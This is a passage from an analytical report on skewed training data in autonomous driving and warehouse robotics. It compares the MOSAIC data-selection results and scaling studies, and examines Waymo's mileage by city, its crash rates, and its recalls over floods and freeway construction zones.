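In an invented example, a dominant city has *a* = 1 point and *τ* = 500, and a minority city has *a* = 5 and *τ* = 1,000. The first clip adds about *a*/*τ*, which is 0.002 points for the dominant city and 0.005 for the minority city. After *n* minority clips, the next one adds 0.005 × e^(−n/1000), which falls to 0.002 when *n* is 1,000 × ln 2.5, or about 916. So MOSAIC takes roughly the first 916 clips from the minority city, then two minority clips for every dominant one.

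With 4,000 clips, it would take about 2,970 from the minority city and 1,030 from the dominant one, for a gain of 5.6 points. A random draw from a pool in which 80% of clips come from the dominant city would gain only 3.8 points, including nearly all of the one point available from the dominant city but only 2.8 of the five available from the minority city.

This arithmetic adds the two gains together, which assumes that the planner learns nothing from one city's clips that it could also learn from the other's. In practice the gains overlap somewhat. In a second experiment, on NAVSIM's smaller and harder training set, the summed curves predicted a score of 90.6 after 800 added clips, but the planner scored 89.1. The fit is also fragile. A curve with two adjustable numbers will nearly always pass through two measurements, so a close fit doesn't show that the curve has the right shape, and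 MOSAIC extends it from 400 clips to several thousand.

### Las Vegas helped least

Las Vegas clips gave the smallest gains, which levelled off early. Boston and Singapore clips helped most at first and made up nearly all of the first 500 clips selected. Pittsburgh clips gave steadier gains and dominated the selection until about the 3,700th clip, when the pool ran out of them.

The table compares MOSAIC with a random draw and two other methods. The scores are EPDMS, and the planner started at 72.0.

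| Clips added | Random | Chameleon | Coreset | MOSAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 72.84 | 72.97 | 76.26 | 77.38 |
| 1,000 | 75.84 | 79.08 | 80.46 | 81.68 |
| 4,000 | 80.38 | 82.92 | 83.63 | 84.25 |
| 8,000 | 82.32 | 84.43 | 84.49 | 85.02 |

At 4,000 clips, MOSAIC scored 3.9 points higher than random choice, but the choice of cities explains only part of that gain. Coreset, which ignores cities and repeatedly picks the clip least like those it already has, scored 3.3 points higher than random choice, though it may have picked many clips from the smaller cities anyway because they look different. MOSAIC's preference for difficult clips also matters. On the NAVSIM set, ranking clips by difficulty without grouping them did about as well as the full method up to 800 clips.

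Chameleon gives better evidence about city shares. It sets a weight for each city and draws that city's clips at random, with no preference for difficult ones. It beat the random draw by 3.2 points at 1,000 clips and 2.5 points at 4,000, so changing the mix of cities probably accounts for much of the improvement. At 250 clips, the two methods performed about the same.

The first 1,000 clips were a random sample, so most of them presumably came from Las Vegas, and the planner had already learned much of what it could from that city's clips. Las Vegas's flat curve therefore doesn't mean that the city is a poor place to record. If the team had started with mostly Boston clips, Boston's curve might have been the flat one. That would still fit the premise, which is about whichever city dominates the data.

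Easy driving may be another reason. On the NAVSIM set, which leaves out the easiest scenes, MOSAIC never led the random draw by more than 1.7 points, though the planner also started at 84.0, which left less room for improvement.

### How the test affects the result

The results also depend on the mix of cities in the test. By Poh and colleagues' count, Las Vegas's share of NAVSIM's test scenes is less than half its share of the training scenes. If the test had the same mix as the training set, each improvement on Las Vegas scenes would count 2.2 times as much, and a random draw would look better. MOSAIC's advantage would probably be smaller for a company whose future work has the same mix as its current data.

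However, Las Vegas still has the largest share of the test, and its clips raised the score least. The score covers all four cities, so the Las Vegas curve also includes any effect those clips had on the planner's driving in Boston or Pittsburgh. This is fairly good evidence for the fifth premise, although a pooled score could hide a gain in one city and a loss in another.

The test includes no city beyond those four. Most of its scenes lie on streets that also appear in the training data, so some of the benefit of Boston clips may come from showing the planner Boston's test streets. The team also seems to have fitted the curves to scores on the same test set used for the final comparison, which would give MOSAIC a small advantage over methods that never used those scores.

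More data in the original proportions helped. Each doubling of the random draw added between 1.4 and 2.6 points, with no sign of levelling off by 8,000 clips. But doubling a random draw also doubles the clips from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, so this doesn't show that more Las Vegas hours alone would have had the same effect.

MOSAIC's lead over the random draw shrank from 5.8 points at 1,000 clips to 2.7 at 8,000. It would vanish if both methods used the whole pool, because they would be training on the same clips. MOSAIC is therefore mainly useful when the training budget is limited. Even counting its trial runs, it needed 57% less computing than random choice to reach the same score at the largest budget. A company that can train on its whole pool can improve the mix only by recording somewhere else.

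The trial runs could help the company decide where to record. Four hundred clips amount to 67 minutes of driving, which is a short test of a new city. But MOSAIC takes each city's most difficult clips, so the company would have to record more than 67 minutes to find them. It would also need labelled road users and maps to score the clips, because the easier-to-obtain signals that Dimlioglu and colleagues tried didn't rank the clips in a similar order.

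### Grouping clips by scene

Dimlioglu and colleagues also report matching the result of full training with 42% fewer clips, in a separate experiment that grouped clips by caption rather than by city. A vision-language model captioned each clip in the NAVSIM pool, and the team sorted the captions into six groups by their wording, including one about pedestrians at crossings, one about parking areas and one about rain and cloud. With 2,400 clips chosen across these groups, the planner did as well as one trained with all 4,141.

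At 2,400 clips, MOSAIC scored about the same with caption groups (90.37) as with city groups (90.31). City labels seem to be a reasonable stand-in for variety, but other labels can work too. The grouping mattered much more for Chameleon, which scored 90.05 with city groups and 87.62 with caption groups, the latter below the 89.42 from random selection.

### Diversity against volume

Jaiswal (2026) makes a stronger claim in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*. Jaiswal trained a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop, on the positions, speeds and headings of up to 21 road users. The model encodes the first 30 time steps of a scenario and predicts a compressed code for the next 20. The "surprise score" is the squared difference between the predicted code and the code the network computes from what actually happened.

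Jaiswal tested each model on 24,988 scenarios from Argoverse 2, which the paper places in Miami and Austin. None of the models had trained on these scenarios.

| Training data | Scenarios | Surprise score |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 63,000 | 0.273 |
| Random sample of nuPlan and Argoverse 2 | 63,000 | 0.228 |
| Argoverse 2 | 200,000 | 0.264 |
| All of nuPlan and Argoverse 2 | 263,000 | 0.236 |

At equal size, the mixed data cut prediction error by 16.5%. But about three quarters of the combined pool comes from Argoverse 2, so a random sample of 63,000 scenarios would include roughly 48,000 from the same source as the test. The nuPlan model's training data included none from that source. The comparison therefore mostly shows that data from the test's own source helps, which is already widely accepted. The paper also treats the nuPlan data as a single geography, although it covers four cities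 on two continents.

The claim about volume therefore depends on the 200,000-scenario model, which scored worse than the mixed model despite having far more data from the test's source. But this model was trained only once, and its training became unstable after about 30 passes through the data. Jaiswal says a lower learning rate would probably have made training more stable and cautions against treating the result as robust, but the paper's conclusion still relies on it.

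The measure is also a problem because each model is scored on its own codes. If one model's codes were all half as large as another's, its surprise score would be a quarter as high, even if it predicted traffic no better. The published formula doesn't correct for this.

The two mixed models are a fairer comparison because both were trained on about the same proportions of nuPlan and Argoverse 2. The model trained on 263,000 scenarios did no better than the one trained on 63,000. More of the same mix may add little, or the score may be a poor measure of what the models learned. A cleaner test of diversity would add Miami scenarios to nuPlan, evaluate the models on Austin and measure how accurately they predict the positions of cars.

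### The case for volume

The opposing view is that most driving skill is general. Keeping a safe distance or judging a cyclist's speed is much the same in any city, so a company might do best to record wherever it is cheapest. Naeinian and colleagues' Las Vegas planner slightly outscored the local planners in Pittsburgh and Singapore, which gives this view some support.

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, studied data volume on a much larger scale at Waymo, using 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. They trained 84 models to predict the movements of road users. The error fell as they used more computing, following a power law with a floor. With ten times the computing, the best choice was a model about 4.3 times as large, trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. When they adapted the models to drive in simulation, failures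 fell in a similar way. They counted a drive as a failure if the model collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver.

They also found that, for the same computing budget, the best driving model is about 50 times smaller than the best language model. They suggest one possible reason is that driving models need more data to learn the less common situations. That would favour collecting more hours of driving, at least if the extra hours contain such situations.

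However, Baniodeh and colleagues increased computing, model size and data together, so their study doesn't show what extra hours would do on their own. They also filtered the recordings for variety and removed duplicates, so the data wasn't simply more hours of the same streets. The driving took place in cities including San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, but they didn't vary the mix of cities, which they list as something to investigate. The study therefore can't show how much an extra hour in San Francisco helps in Phoenix, let alone in a city with no data.

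Another of their experiments suggests that a small site could get more from its recordings by also training on the paths of other road users. They trained models only on those paths and tested them on the path of Waymo's own car. The models did reasonably well, and every 10 miles of observed driving were worth 2 to 3 miles driven by Waymo's drivers. A car in a new city records many local drivers at once, so an hour of recording there may be more useful for training than the car's own path alone. Waymo's vehicles recorded all the observed traffic, though, so the result may not hold for recordings from other sources.

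*Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) comes closer to testing the effect of volume alone. The team trained the same model on between 100,000 and 2 million video segments, with the same number of training steps each time. They measured error as the average distance between the human driver's path over six seconds and the closest of six predicted paths. The error fell by 13% between 100,000 and 500,000 segments, from 1.016 metres to 0.880, but by less than 1% between 500,000 and 2 million, to 0.874. Because the number of steps was fixed, the model saw each segment less often in the larger sets, so longer training on those sets might have reduced the error further.

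The test regions were separate from the training regions, which makes this a better test of new places than either MOSAIC or the Waymo study. But the full data set covers more than 1,700 cities in 25 countries, and a larger sample from it probably includes more places as well as more hours, so the improvement up to 500,000 segments could come from either. Comparing 500,000 segments from 100 cities with 500,000 from all 1,700 could separate the two effects.

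### One city's share in steps

A company with a little data from a new city needs to know how much a small increase would help. No public driving study seems to have varied one city's share in several steps while keeping the total amount of data fixed. In the closest test, Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data, and two of their planners scored about 11 points lower there.

Poh and colleagues made a smaller change by accident when they divided NAVSIM by area, which raised Singapore's share from 6.1% to 9.4%. They suspected this was why Latent TransFuser did better on unfamiliar streets in Singapore, but a direct test was inconclusive.

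*Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training* (2026) did fix the amount of added data at 50,000 synthetic scenes while comparing ways to choose the mix. The best method scored 85.6 and a uniform mix scored 84.9. This difference is much smaller than MOSAIC's, but the study mixed real and synthetic data rather than data from different cities.

Two points are too few to show the shape of the curve. Suppose that Pittsburgh's score rises with its share of the data along the same kind of curve that MOSAIC uses. Two very different curves would both match the 11-point difference between a share of zero and 9.2%:

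| Pittsburgh's share | Gain if the curve flattens early (*τ* = 2%) | Gain if it flattens late (*τ* = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| 9.2% | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 18.4% | 11.1 | 15.4 |

If the first curve is right, a few hours of recording in each new city would recover most of the loss, and doubling Pittsburgh's share would be a waste. If the second is right, most of the loss would remain at a 2% share, and doubling Pittsburgh's share would add 4.4 points. Testing shares of 1%, 2% and 5%, with Las Vegas scenes making up the rest of the total, would give strong evidence of which curve is closer to the truth.

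## Robotaxi fleets entering new cities

Waymo publishes its mileage and crash rates for several cities, and American law requires it to report safety defects. These records allow a rough test of whether a real fleet's data is skewed and whether its cars do noticeably worse in the cities that supply less of it. The evidence can't be as clean as that from the NAVSIM experiments, because robotaxi companies are unlikely to drop a city from their training data to measure the effect.

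### Why the recordings cluster

Companies chose their first cities partly because they would be easy. Toews, who had worked at the robotaxi developer Zoox, lists a large market, a simple street layout, permissive state law and mild weather among the attractions in *How AV companies are picking their U.S. launch markets*. He expected the first services to appear where it never snows and seldom rains, because sensors still struggled with bad weather. The developer Aptiv was drawn to Las Vegas by its climate, tourists and flat grid of streets. Aptiv's self-driving unit later became part of Motional, which helps explain why Las Vegas dominates Motional's nuPlan dataset.

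Waymo chose Phoenix in 2016 for similar reasons. Waymo's Chris Ludwick explains in Tech Brew's *Why some robotaxi companies are looking for their Goldilocks cities* that Phoenix had fast, wide roads but also new infrastructure and relatively few pedestrians and cyclists. It also had friendly regulators and no snow or ice. The densest cities are the hardest to drive in but probably among the most lucrative, so profit can be a reason to choose them instead. Once a service is running, its customers largely decide where the cars drive, so the cars record the most data in the busiest cities.

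National laws can also keep recordings from leaving a country. In 2021, China required companies to store important vehicle data inside the country unless they passed a security assessment. Such rules affect companies that operate in several countries, but they can't explain the clustering of Waymo's driverless miles, since all the published ones come from American cities.

### Waymo's miles by city

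The table combines two editions of Waymo's published mileage, in millions of miles without a human driver. The last column gives the company's own calculation of the reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers.

| City | To December 2025 | To June 2026 | Share in June | Fewer injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 68.6 | 92.1 | 34.0% | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 53.5 | 82.4 | 30.4% | 90% |
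| Los Angeles | 37.9 | 67.1 | 24.7% | 65% |
| Austin | 10.7 | 21.1 | 7.8% | 84% |
| Atlanta | not listed | 8.6 | 3.2% | 87% |

The effective number of cities (one divided by the sum of the squared shares) was 3.6 in June, up from 3.2 in December. Part of the rise comes from adding Atlanta to the list, and miles also became more evenly spread across the original four cities. Los Angeles added 29 million miles in those six months and Phoenix added 24 million.

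These figures cover only part of the fleet. The five cities account for the entire published total, but by June Waymo also carried passengers in Miami, Nashville, Orlando, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. If each of those six had supplied 5 million miles, which is probably an overestimate, the effective number of cities would be about 4.4 out of 11.

Driverless miles are also only a proxy for training data, which includes supervised driving and simulation. Still, the first premise looks sound for a company expanding this fast. If the 14 cities Waymo served in September 2026 had equal weight, about two thirds of the published miles would have come from different cities.

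The crash figures don't show the loss that the fourth premise predicts. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars did better in Austin and Atlanta than in Phoenix and Los Angeles, which supplied far more miles. The cars' injury-crash rate was also lowest in Austin, at 0.52 per million miles, and highest in Los Angeles, at 0.86. If the cars were much more dangerous in cities that supplied a small share of the data, Austin and Atlanta should have had the worse results.

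This is useful evidence against a large effect, but crash rates are a rough measure of how well the model performs in a city. Roughly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, and in many of these another driver probably hit the Waymo from behind. The rates also cover only the conditions in which Waymo lets its cars drive.

### Ten cars at a time

In January 2025, Waymo announced test trips to more than ten cities, with about ten vehicles in each and a person at the wheel. According to Engadget's *Waymo to test its driverless system in ten new cities in 2025* (2025), the company wanted places very different from those its system had driven in, but it also chose San Diego, which resembles cities it already served, to check that its cars drove well there "without having a ton of prior driving information". This is close to a zero-shot test, and its results would be useful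 to outsiders.

Waymo has mostly described its method. In a statement quoted by Tech Brew (2025), the company says it compares its driving in a new city with a proven baseline, looks for local peculiarities and refines the software where necessary. It claims that these peculiarities are "becoming fewer with every city", but gives no count. A much better test would be how often a human had to take over during the first week in each city.

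Waymo's expansion has sped up, which fits the claim. Waymo took about four years to go from selecting Phoenix to opening its service there to the general public. In November 2025, Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) described a "generalizable Driver" and announced driverless operation in Miami, with Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando to follow within weeks. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) announced the first public riders in the last four cities on a single day in February.

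Waymo opened its service to selected riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa later in the year, and by 14 October anyone could hail a ride in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa, according to the company's *From the road* (2026). But a company with more money, more cars and more experience with local officials would also expand faster, even if each city needed as much local data as before.

### Denver's missing winter

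Denver is a harder test because its climate differs from that of every city Waymo had opened before. The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* puts Denver's average snowfall at about 56 inches a year, compared with under five in Nashville, previously the coldest city Waymo served.

By October 2025, Waymo had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snow, according to its *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), and more than 100 million miles without a driver. Even 100,000 miles in snow would equal only about a thousandth of the driverless total. This imbalance is much larger than any between the five cities in the table.

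Waymo began testing in Denver in September 2025, but the city then had its hottest, driest winter in nearly a century. Westword's *Will Denver’s Snowless Winter Affect Waymo’s Rollout?* reports that the company said the weather would not stop the launch, because "what one vehicle learns benefits the entire fleet". Its cars had encountered snowstorms in Minneapolis and freezing rain in the Northeast, and it released videos of winter driving in six cities.

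Much of this experience should carry over, since slush calls for lower speeds in any city. Other winter problems depend more on the place. For example, driving data from Minneapolis won't show which streets Denver clears first. Frances Zhu, who studies autonomous systems at the Colorado School of Mines, told Westword that driverless cars struggle with inconsistent ploughing and must rely on maps and surrounding vehicles when snow hides the lane markings. *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Waymo was still learning "how each city responds to snow", including closures and road maintenance.

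Waymo began passenger service in Denver on 1 September 2026 with "dozens" of cars (Prentzel, 2026). It didn't say at the launch whether they would drive in snow. On 23 November, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported that the company was still testing in snow and winter conditions. Yet in January, before an ice storm in Atlanta, Waymo had described its cars as "all-weather drivers" (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026).

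If the cars aren't ready for snow, they will most likely stay parked. A crash rate per mile doesn't measure this, because it includes only miles driven. A new city may therefore get worse service even if its safety record is as good as elsewhere.

Pausing service can also preserve the skew. A fleet that stops whenever it snows collects no recordings of driverless operation in snow, so the company has to make up for that with supervised test drives or simulation.

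### Cars in floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo described the incident in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The Next Web (2026) places the event in San Antonio, where Waymo had begun carrying public riders about two months earlier.

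The recall file documents only this one event, although press reports often describe several cars driving into water. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles because Waymo considered the whole driverless fleet affected. On the day of the event, the company began using weather limits and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flood risk was high. It was still developing a permanent fix when it submitted the file in May.

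A month after the San Antonio event, another empty car got stuck during a downpour in Atlanta. Waymo then paused service there and in Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin, as the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* reports. Up to this point, scarce local data seemed a plausible explanation, because four of the six cities had opened to the public in 2026 or shortly before, and Atlanta had the fewest miles of the five cities in the table.

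The events in San Francisco in November make that explanation less convincing, because the city had supplied a large part of the fleet's driverless miles. At least five Waymos became stranded in flooded streets there, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Downtown received 2.31 inches of rain that day, the most for the date since 1918. Waymo paused its Bay Area service, resumed it, and paused it again on 23 November before more storms.

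The failures may have had different causes. The San Antonio car kept driving towards deep water, while videos from San Francisco showed cars stopped and blocking traffic. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes the San Francisco cars as seemingly "unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water. The changes after April may have made the cars stop more readily, but no public account establishes this.

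### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo's freeway problems began in the two areas where it had driven most. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day, started updating its software on 16 June and began resuming freeway service on 25 June.

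The problem continued after the update. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction zone in California, and the next day a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides in every market (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

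Phoenix and the Bay Area supply 64% of the published miles, so a shortage of local driving is an unlikely explanation. A shortage of freeway driving is more plausible, because Waymo began offering public freeway rides in these areas only about a year ago. Fast Company (2025) quotes the company as arguing that freeways look much more alike across states than surface streets do. If so, a shared model that fails on a Phoenix freeway should also fail on one in California, and a similar fault did appear there within a month.

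### Rival explanations

Several explanations are possible for the floods and the construction zones:

- The sensors may have missed the hazard. This doesn't fit the San Antonio event, because the car detected the water. It could fit some of the freeway events, since Waymo's filing mentions a failure to recognise construction zones.
- The software may have ranked the risks wrongly. This best matches Waymo's own descriptions. The San Antonio car slowed when it should have stopped, and some cars on freeways gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. An earlier recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), involved cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again too soon.
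- The maps may have lacked a closure or a flood-prone road. Waymo changed its maps after the flood and improved its handling of planned construction zones. But keeping cars away from a hazard by changing a map doesn't show that the map caused the original mistake.
- The hazard may be too rare everywhere for the model to have learned it. San Francisco's record rain fits this, as does the power cut of December 2025, when Waymos froze and blocked traffic there. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, covers that episode.

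None of these sources names scarce local data as a cause. Waymo left the cause blank in both the flood and freeway filings, so the official record doesn't rule that out. Software can rank flood risk wrongly because it was trained on too few floods.

But floods are probably scarce throughout Waymo's recordings, partly because the company started in a dry city. The relevant skew would then be toward dry weather, and a flood recorded in Houston would help a car in San Antonio more than many hours of dry driving recorded in San Antonio.

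### The case for a general driver

Waymo's best argument is that most of what driving requires is the same from city to city. The crash figures from Austin and Atlanta support this for ordinary driving, and so does the simulator experiment in which a planner trained in Boston learned to drive in Singapore without recordings of local drivers. A general driver can still need a small amount of local refinement, which is what Waymo claims.

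Wayve, a British developer, has similarly reported that a few hundred hours of American driving were enough to adapt a model trained mainly in Britain. If that holds outside the company's own tests, performance in a new place improves quickly with the first local recordings, and having only a small share of the training data does little lasting harm there. The result would still be evidence that some local data helps.

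Tesla has a different reason to expect its system to work in new cities. It can learn from cars that its customers drive in many places, so its training data need not cluster in its robotaxi cities. It also relies on cameras alone, which makes a large fleet cheaper. Its robotaxi plans have still followed the usual pattern of favoring warm cities. In November 2025, Fast Company listed its launch cities as Austin, Dallas, Houston, Las Vegas, Miami and Phoenix. A year later, according to WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026), Tesla and Waymo were both bringing their cars to Detroit.

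### The case for proving each city

A self-driving system can work well in new cities without anyone outside the company being able to show it. Scott Moura, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, finds Waymo's lower rates of crashes with pedestrians and cyclists promising, but he told KUNC (*Waymo has arrived in Denver*, 2026) that it remains to be seen whether the cars are safer in Denver in bad weather and around road construction. He has some reason for caution about construction, since one of the cars had recently driven past barricades into a Denver farmers market.

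It will take a long time to answer his question from crash records. Suppose 50 cars in Denver each drive 150 miles a day, or about 2.7 million miles a year in total. At the fleet's average rate, they would have fewer than two injury crashes a year. If it snows on 30 of those days and the cars keep driving, the expected number of injury crashes in snow is about 0.15. Even if snow tripled the rate, almost two winters in three would pass without one. Other evidence is therefore needed for Denver, such as how often supervised cars make mistakes in snow.

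This argument is about proof, so it doesn't contradict Waymo's claim about learning. But it does mean that past performance elsewhere is a weak guarantee under new conditions. The freeway failures are a warning, because the problem returned in the Bay Area after Waymo had diagnosed it, updated every car and resumed service.

Regulators already require some separate proof, although they often define it by driving conditions as well as by city. In the European Union, an automated driving system is approved for a specific operational design domain, which includes the weather, and the car must bring itself to a safe state when it reaches the limits of that domain. Waymo plans to start service in Munich in late 2027, so it will need a European regulator to agree on how much snow its cars may drive in.

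## Warehouse robots and the dominant customer

The argument about skew toward a few cities in robotaxi data roughly applies to skew toward a few customers in warehouse robot data, but there is much less evidence for it. Driving researchers can download recordings from four cities and leave one out of training, while warehouse recordings belong to companies with little reason to publish them. The closest experiments use research robots doing other tasks, and they don't vary one customer's share of the data.

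### What differs between warehouses

A picking arm takes items out of a bin and puts them in a shipping box. Its suction cup needs a fairly smooth surface to hold a vacuum, so it leaks air on mesh and wrinkled film. Clear film can also leave holes in a depth camera's image. Deep bins restrict the arm's movement, and lighting and bin colours vary. Some sites may use fingers instead of suction, but that is a difference between robot bodies rather than skew.

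Symbotic, an American company that builds automated warehouses around mobile robots, has customers that handle quite different goods. According to MarketBeat's *Symbotic Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*, the drinks distributor Southern Glazer's has fairly standardized case sizes, while Walmart is adding a system for individual items. Symbotic deployed more than 1,000 larger robots in 2026 to handle a broader range of products, and it had not yet built its first prototype for perishable goods.

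Clients can also disagree about what counts as a correct pick, which creates conditional shift, as with the dented cartons. This is a particular problem for robots that learn from their own successes, because somebody has to define success. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, an attempt at flower arranging fails if the robot moves the vase by more than 2 centimetres. A client who would tolerate 5 centimetres would label some of those failures as successes. The shared model would then learn to copy them, even on robots working for a stricter client.

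### Rigid boxes and soft bags

Suppose client A ships mostly rigid boxes and client B mostly soft bags. The model learns from A's boxes to place the suction cup at the centre of the largest flat face and lift quickly. On a half-filled bag of rice, that spot may be loose film, so the cup can lose its seal. The quick lift can also swing the bag into the side of the bin. Overlapping bags also lack the straight edges that show where one box ends and the next begins, so the arm may pick up two at once.

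The figures in this table are invented. They assume the model succeeds on 99% of boxes and on either 90% or 95% of bags.

| | Client A | Client B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded picks | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share of bags | 5% | 80% | 12.5% |
| Success with 90% on bags | 98.6% | 91.8% | 97.9% |
| Success with 95% on bags | 98.8% | 95.8% | 98.5% |

The pooled score looks good, but with 90% success on bags, B's failure rate is more than five times A's. Bags may simply be harder to pick up, so the gap alone doesn't show that a different mix of training data would help. If a different mix raised success on bags to 95%, B's overall success rate would rise by four points and A's by about a quarter of a point, so A, which supplies most of the data, would have little reason to ask for the change.

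The model in this example isn't badly short of bag data, since A alone supplies 45,000 bag picks. It can also distinguish bags from other items, so it doesn't have to compromise between the two clients. B would be worse off if A sold no bags. A dominant customer with varied goods should therefore do less harm than one with uniform goods. Training on Walmart's range would probably prepare a robot fairly well for a drinks distributor's cases, but training on those cases seems much less likely to prepare it for Walmart's range.

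### One customer with most of the revenue

Basu (2026) reports in *Should Investors Worry About Symbotic's Walmart Exposure?* that Walmart accounted for more than 84% of Symbotic's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Symbotic reported total revenue of $2,247 million for that year, so Walmart's share was about $1.9 billion. Symbotic's effective number of customers by revenue was at most 1.42.

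A customer's share of Symbotic's revenue could differ widely from its share of the data. Building and installing systems brought in 93% of Symbotic's revenue in its latest reported quarter, according to CMC Markets' *SYM Stock*. A warehouse brings in much more revenue during construction than in operation, but it produces hardly any recordings of normal work until it is running, when it can record every day. A customer whose warehouses were finished years ago could therefore supply a large share of the data and a small share of the revenue. Each customer's share of completed picks would be a much better guide to its share of the data. The revenue figures also can't show whether Symbotic trains one model on recordings from all its customers.

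Even if Walmart supplied 84% of the data, the data would be concentrated but not necessarily skewed. In October 2026, Walmart and Symbotic expanded their agreement to cover 25 regional distribution centres, with an initial commitment of about $6 billion. If most of next year's robots also work for Walmart, the data may match the planned work quite well. The main argument for calling the data skewed is that the robots should serve other customers equally well, such as Southern Glazer's or Medline, Symbotic's first health-care customer.

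### When clients withhold their recordings

A supplier may need a client's permission to pool recordings from the client's warehouse. The client might refuse because the images reveal its products and sales volumes, or because it doesn't want to help train a competitor's robots. It might also let the supplier use the recordings only for the client's own robots, which would likewise keep the recordings out of the shared model's training data.

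Suppose one client has 60% of a supplier's robots, eight small clients have 5% each, and all of them supply data in proportion to their robots. The effective number of sites is 2.6. If four of the small clients opt out, the dominant client's share of the data rises to 75%, the effective number falls to 1.7, and the mismatch between the data and current work rises from zero to 20%.

If the dominant client opts out instead, the supplier loses 60% of its recordings. The remaining data is perfectly even, so the effective number rises to 8, but the mismatch between the data and the work rises to 60%. A supplier that tracked only the effective number would think its data had improved.

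How much a client is hurt by opting out depends on its goods. A client with ordinary boxes could withhold its recordings and still get a good model from everyone else's, but one with unusual packaging can't rely on this because other clients may not be recording anything similar. The seriousness of the problem also depends largely on how often real clients opt out, which this example doesn't show.

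### More places or more demonstrations

The best evidence on what a robot arm needs in order to work somewhere new comes from *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024). The team used hand-held grippers so people could record demonstrations in many real places without bringing a robot. In one experiment, they recorded about 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different object in each, for each of two tasks, pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad. They trained models on various fractions of the demonstrations from 1 to 32 of the places, and tested them in eight new places with new objects.

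Testers scored each attempt from 0 to 1. As the number of places grew, the gap between the average score and 1 shrank roughly as a power law. Extra demonstrations from the same places stopped helping at 50 per place (400 for 8 places, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32).

The team then tried this recipe on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people recorded 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places in one afternoon. The resulting models succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of trials in new places.

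This supports the fifth premise more directly than the driving studies do, because the team varied places and demonstrations separately. If the same threshold held in warehouses, a dominant client's recordings beyond the first 50 or so per task would be of little help to other clients. A small client might need only a few dozen recordings to be well represented, however small its share. But the study used similar numbers of demonstrations from each place, so it can't show whether thousands of extra recordings from one place would skew the model toward that place.

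A success rate of 90% is also far too low for a warehouse, because an arm that attempts 500 picks an hour would fail 50 times. The team's fitted curve implies that raising the mouse score from 0.93 to 0.99 would take 1,191 places instead of 32. The last few percent may also depend on rare situations that 50 demonstrations don't include.

In another experiment, the team recorded four objects in each of 16 places and varied how many places, and how many objects per place, they used. With only a few places, more objects per place improved the model's performance in new places. With 16 places, the benefit was negligible. New places were harder for the robot than new objects in both tasks. For a supplier with few clients, a dominant client with a wide range of goods can therefore make up for some of the missing clients, but probably not for differences in bins and lighting.

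Success also varied between the test places. For pouring water, it averaged 85%, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across the eight places. But each place had only five trials, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 16 points. The variation is therefore poor evidence that success was much lower in some places than in others.

### When the bin gives the wrong clue

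A model may also learn to associate the look of a place with a particular action. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, call this shortcut learning when the cue is irrelevant to the task. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on a real arm using two sets of demonstrations, each with its own camera position and instruction. When they swapped the pairings, the arm succeeded only 20% of the time and often carried out the instruction paired with that camera position in training.

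Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, raised success to 75%. Generating artificial views from the other camera position raised it to 55%. The experiment was small, but the improvement is large and the explanation is plausible.

Client A's grey bins might always hold boxes and client B's blue bins might always hold bags. A model could then choose its grip by the colour of the bin. This would work well until A, the dominant client, started selling bagged goods, and then A's robots would start to fail too. Recognising the site helped in the earlier example of following gaps because the sites needed different gaps, but here it makes the model's behaviour worse because the right grip depends on the item and not on its owner. If bin colour and type of goods always go together in the training data, the model can't learn from that data which one matters.

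Xing and colleagues measure the link between background and task on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (each determines the other). For two equally large data sets with nothing in common, the link is

4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety of tasks and backgrounds within the two sets, measured in bits. If each client has one kind of item and one kind of bin, C is zero and the link is 1. If each has eight equally common kinds of items and eight equally common backgrounds, each of the four lists contributes 3 bits, so C is 12 and the link falls to 0.25.

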